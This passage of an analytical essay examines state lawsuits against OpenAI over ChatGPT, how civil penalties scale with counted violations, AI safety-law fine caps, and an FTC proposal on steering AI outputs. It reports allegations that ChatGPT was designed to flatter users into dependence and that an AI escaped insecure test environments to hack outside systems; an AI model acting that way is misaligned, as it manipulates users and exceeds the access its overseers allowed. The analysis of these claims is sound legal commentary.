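- the chatbot's own use of "I" and emotional language, which Florida considers a false claim to human qualities

Florida alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, given advice on murder and made minors addicted to it. The state also alleges that Altman personally pushed through the release of the GPT-4o model without sufficient safety review.

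Some of these statements would be easier to prove false than others. American courts tend to excuse vague boasts, known as puffery, because no reasonable buyer relies on them. OpenAI could argue that its mission is puffery, or that Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is. A claim about testing is more like the start-up's claim about its AI tutor, because the company's own records should show whether it did the tests.

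Four of Florida's ten counts rely on the state's consumer law, which allows up to $10,000 per willful violation. A violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so Florida does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to lie. The other counts include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, said OpenAI and Altman could be liable "for potentially up to billions of dollars", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Each billion in consumer-law penalties would require at least 100,000 violations. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT and that OpenAI collects their data without their parents' consent. If a court found 50,000 such children and counted one violation for each, the maximum penalty would be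 $500 million.

A penalty on Altman personally would fall on the person who allegedly made the decision, whereas OpenAI's investors bear the cost of its fines. Suing him serves a different purpose from suing the owner of a shell company, because OpenAI can pay its own fines.

On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, treats Arizona's suit as a good guide to the consumer law claims. Arizona alleges that OpenAI:

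- made false statements about safety, human oversight and how suitable ChatGPT is for teenagers
- concealed that it had designed ChatGPT to flatter people and seem human, so that they would come to depend on it
- offered an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks
- provided medical, legal and accounting advice that was unlicensed and often inaccurate
- failed to secure its test environments, which let its AI hack outside systems, and hid this from consumers

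The other states add claims under their own laws. Arkansas and Montana accuse OpenAI of misusing minors' data, and Iowa alleges harm to older residents, for which it can seek a larger penalty.

The states also want to change what OpenAI does. According to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026), Iowa is asking the court to make OpenAI delete residents' data and suspend new tests of advanced models until outsiders verify its safeguards. Idaho wants to stop such tests outside secure environments. Orders like these could cost OpenAI more than the fines. The company's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, so losing even 1% of a year's sales to a delay would cost it $200 million, the same as the maximum fines for 20,000 violations in Florida.

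### OpenAI's reply and the state of the cases

OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, but admits that no system is perfect. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's claims that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures describe typical use, but the states are mostly concerned with what happens to a vulnerable minority.

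Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will argue that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes and that the people harmed were in crisis before they used it. OpenAI has already made a related argument in private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

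Neither argument helps OpenAI much against a claim that its advertisements were false. The company wrote the advertisements itself, and a state can show that an advertisement misled people without settling who is responsible for a chatbot's words. The arguments are stronger against the claims about addictive design or about the chatbot saying "I".

No reported ruling has yet decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone. In September a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked on 28 September for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). That is the latest reported step in Florida, and the eight other suits were still at an early stage in late October.

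Forty-two states led by New York are also investigating OpenAI, and on the day of the eight suits the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Detection in the ordinary sense is therefore hardly a problem, but proving what OpenAI knew is difficult. Zweifel-Keegan describes the states' shared evidence, mainly chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts, as limited for now.

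### How a penalty grows with the number of violations

The states are copying a strategy that worked against Meta in cases about social media. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. State law caps the penalty at $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have found at least 75,000 violations. In August 2026 a judge ordered a further $567 million in relief. That month Meta also agreed to a settlement with nearly every state, worth up to $18 billion.

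The number of violations can matter more than the penalty for each one. In 1973, California's Supreme Court heard a case against door-to-door encyclopedia sellers who had allegedly told each customer several lies. It counted one violation per customer rather than one per lie. Six years later, in a case about newspaper advertisements, a California appeal court counted one violation for the publication and another for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it. It reasoned that this count bears some relation to what the advertiser stood to gain.

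*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), another case unrelated to AI, shows how large the result can be. California sued the company over pelvic mesh, an implant for women with incontinence or prolapsed organs. The courts found that its instructions and marketing had concealed serious risks, including long-term pain. California's laws against unfair competition and false advertising each allow a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, and a court can impose penalties under both laws for the same brochure. The trial judge chose $1,250 per violation, half the maximum.

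| | Violations | Penalty at $1,250 each |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition law | 153,351 | $191.7 million |
| False advertising law | 121,844 | $152.3 million |
| Trial court's total | 275,195 | $344.0 million |
| Removed on appeal | About 33,600 | $42.0 million |
| **Final penalty** | **About 241,600** | **$302.0 million** |

The appeals court removed the penalties for sales representatives' conversations with doctors and similar events, because California could not show what the representatives had said in most of them. It kept the penalties for printed material. A state suing a chatbot company may find counting violations easier, since the company's servers probably record how many people opened a page or saw an advertisement in the app.

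Johnson & Johnson argued that the penalty was unconstitutional. The Eighth Amendment bans excessive fines, which the US Supreme Court interprets as fines "grossly disproportional" to the offence. California courts consider how blameworthy the defendant was, how the penalty compares with the harm, what similar laws allow and whether the defendant can pay. The appeal court upheld the $302 million penalty, which was less than 0.5% of the company's net worth of about $70 billion. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

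Considering ability to pay therefore protects a small company much more than a large one. That makes sense for collecting the money, but a large company's wealth doesn't show how much it gained from a lie. If its wealth far exceeds that gain, the Constitution may permit a fine many times larger than deterrence requires.

California got so much partly because it refused to join the other states' settlement. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson paid nearly $117 million to 41 states and the District of Columbia over the same products, an average of about $2.8 million each. California received roughly a hundred times that average, which its larger size can't fully explain. The attorneys general suing OpenAI have also filed separately, which Zweifel-Keegan attributes to wanting local juries to hear the cases. If each of the eight had a 30% chance of winning and the results were independent, the chance of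 at least one victory would be 94%. The real figure is probably lower because the cases share much of their evidence, but OpenAI would still have to win all eight to avoid penalties entirely.

### A chatbot with a million users

Suppose a company falsely advertises that tests have shown its chatbot is safe for teenagers. It has a million users in one state, and 100,000 of them see the claim. The company runs 20 different advertisements over a year and earns an extra $5 million in the state as a result. The table uses Florida's $10,000 maximum and the $1,250 from the Johnson & Johnson case, and leaves out any redress.

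| What the court counts | Violations | Penalty at $10,000 | Break-even probability | Penalty at $1,250 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole campaign | 1 | $10,000 | None | $1,250 | None |
| Each advertisement | 20 | $200,000 | None | $25,000 | None |
| Each day | 365 | $3.65 million | None | $456,250 | None |
| Each user who saw the claim | 100,000 | $1 billion | 0.5% | $125 million | 4% |
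| Each user | 1,000,000 | $10 billion | 0.05% | $1.25 billion | 0.4% |

In the first three rows, the lie is profitable even if the company is certain to lose in court. The $125 million in the fourth row is close to the $100 million fine needed under Becker's model to cancel a $5 million gain at a 5% detection probability. The $10 billion in the last row is probably too high, since it is 2,000 times the company's gain and 900,000 of the users never saw the claim.

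But a company deciding whether to lie does not know which row a court will choose. If it expects a 10% chance of a $125 million fine and a 90% chance of a $25,000 fine, the average is about $12.5 million, and the break-even probability rises from 4% to 40%. Clearer rules on counting violations would strengthen deterrence without raising any maximum penalty, and honest companies would know what they were risking.

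Iowa's law is clearer than most about how to count violations, and its rule favours the company. The maximum is $40,000 per violation, four times Florida's, but repeating the same conduct to more people does not by itself create more violations. If a court treated the campaign as one course of conduct, the penalty could be $40,000 however many people saw it. Nebraska is seeking $50,000 per violation under a law on online services for minors, and Idaho is seeking $5,000 under its own law. Until a court decides what counts as a violation, it is hard to estimate from these figures how much a company might owe in total.

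A national advertising campaign also earns money in states that never sue. Florida and the eight other states together have about one in seven Americans. If a company earned the same amount per person from a false claim in every state, and each of the nine courts took only what the company had gained from local residents, the company would keep about six-sevenths of its gain. To make the campaign unprofitable, each court would have to impose a penalty of about seven times the local gain, even if all nine states were certain to win.

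### Laws that stop at $1 million

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which train the most computationally demanding AI models. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as a risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

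A large developer that breaks these rules can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers above the same revenue threshold and also penalises false statements. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing.

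For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 hours of sales. For OpenAI, with annual revenue of $20 billion, it is about 26 minutes of sales.

| Gain from a false statement | Break-even, one violation at $1 million | Break-even, a later violation at $3 million | Break-even, ten violations at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 3.3% | 1% |
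| $500,000 | 50% | 16.7% | 5% |
| $2 million | None | 66.7% | 20% |
| $50 million | None | None | None |

A $50 million gain is plausible. Suppose a developer skips a month of testing whether its model could help with biological weapons, announces that it did the tests and releases the model a month early. If the model brings in $200 million of revenue a month, a quarter of it profit, the lie is worth $50 million. Even if detection were certain and every violation drew the maximum penalty, California would have to prove more than 50 violations to make the lie unprofitable. It is unclear whether one false sentence repeated in 50 documents would count as 50 violations.

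A developer might face a larger penalty for a less serious lie. If it misled 100,000 Floridians about whether its chatbot was suitable for teenagers, the maximum penalty could be $1 billion. If it misled Californian officials about whether its model could help someone make a weapon, the maximum for one statement would be $1 million. The second lie could contribute to many deaths, and few people outside the company could discover it, so by Polinsky and Shavell's rule it should carry the much larger fine.

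The cap matters less when a false statement also reaches consumers. Penalties under California's unfair competition law are normally added to those under other laws, so the state could try to seek both from a developer that put the false claim about weapons testing in its advertising. That would be harder if the claim appeared only in a technical document that few customers had read.

SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously within the company. This should raise the chance of detection, perhaps considerably, but even certain detection can't make up for a fine that is smaller than the gain from breaking the law.

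There is a reasonable case for keeping these fines low, because high fines could make safety frameworks vaguer. A developer writes its own framework, and more precise promises are easier to break. If a broken promise could cost $500 million, the developer's lawyers would replace "we will test every model for four weeks" with "we will test models as appropriate". The public and the attorney general would then learn less. The law could reduce this problem by setting minimum standards for what a framework must contain and reserving the largest penalties for deliberate lies about having run tests.

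### Whether large penalties would make useful AI disappear

Opponents of state regulation think fining AI companies too much is the bigger danger. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump argued that American AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome rules, and that 50 different sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. OpenAI makes a milder version of this argument, asking states for policies that apply "to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

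The economic argument is that a chatbot with millions of users will give some of them harmful answers, and that a fine multiplied by the number of users can far exceed the harm. Suppose a million people in a state ask a chatbot about their health, and the answers are worth $30 a year to each of them, or $30 million in total. Bad answers cause $5 million of harm, and the developer earns $2 million. If the developer expects a 1% chance of a $1 billion penalty, its expected penalty is $10 million, which is more than it earns, so it switches off health answers. The public then loses a net benefit of $25 million a year.

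But most of these laws penalise companies for deceiving people, and a company can stop doing that without switching anything off. The developer could keep answering health questions and stop advertising that its answers are as reliable as a doctor's. EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a commentary by a privacy organisation that supports the suit, states that "No law has an AI exemption." Vitamin sellers already risk a penalty for every customer they mislead, and it is hard to see why chatbot sellers should be treated more leniently.

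This reply works well for claims about safety testing but less well for complaints about the product itself. Florida objects to a design that lets teenagers use ChatGPT for long periods, and Arizona objects to inaccurate professional advice. More honest advertising would not resolve either complaint. To avoid those penalties, OpenAI might have to demand identification from every user or refuse many legal and medical questions, and people who cannot afford a lawyer or a doctor would lose the most.

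The nine states could limit over-deterrence by asking for very large penalties only where they can prove that OpenAI knew a statement was false. Florida's "should have known" standard is broader, so a company is more likely to pay for an honest mistake. Judges can correct for this by choosing a lower amount per violation, but a company cannot count on that when planning its next product.

### The FTC's warning about obeying state law

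Trump's executive order also directed the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deception applies to AI, and when that ban overrides state laws that make companies alter truthful outputs. On 1 July 2026 the agency published a proposed policy statement on the "Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems". The agency argues that customers expect the most accurate answers possible because AI companies advertise their chatbots as helpful, so a company that steers a model towards another objective without telling customers has probably deceived them. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the agency warned that companies could be deceiving customers if they alter outputs to comply with legislation in Colorado and other states.

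A state could then penalize a developer for not changing its model, and the FTC could take action against the same developer for changing it. The state is the greater threat because the FTC usually can't fine a first offender. The FTC also says a company can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that its system has objectives other than accuracy. For most developers, the cheapest course would be to obey the state and add the disclosure.

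In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026), Keith Fentonmiller doubts that a disclosure would always work. He gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that is open about its Catholic outlook but also promises to tell users the truth. Users might find the two messages hard to reconcile, and the disclosure could then fail the FTC's own standards. As a result, a religious chatbot could be charged with false advertising for giving religious answers.

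Fentonmiller's main objection is constitutional. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects video games and a platform's choices about which content to present, and he thinks it protects chatbot design too. He argues that what the FTC calls steering is editing. In 2004 the agency declined to challenge Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the content of the news. He adds that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived customer. DoNotPay and Workado, by contrast, had made specific claims that the FTC could check.

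That contrast is persuasive because an agency can test whether a detector is 98% accurate, but often nobody can say which answer to a political question is most accurate. If the FTC acted on the proposal, companies might face penalties without being able to tell in advance whether they were deceiving anyone, and that uncertainty can lead to over-deterrence.

The FTC's theory could also help the states it was meant to restrain. Arizona alleges that OpenAI hid from users that it had designed ChatGPT to be flattering. If customers expect accuracy, and undisclosed steering away from it is deceptive, then it is also deceptive to design a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear, without telling them, so that they keep subscribing. The statement was still a proposal in the latest reports, from July 2026. Even a final version would only set out how the FTC interprets existing law, and state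 courts would not have to follow it.
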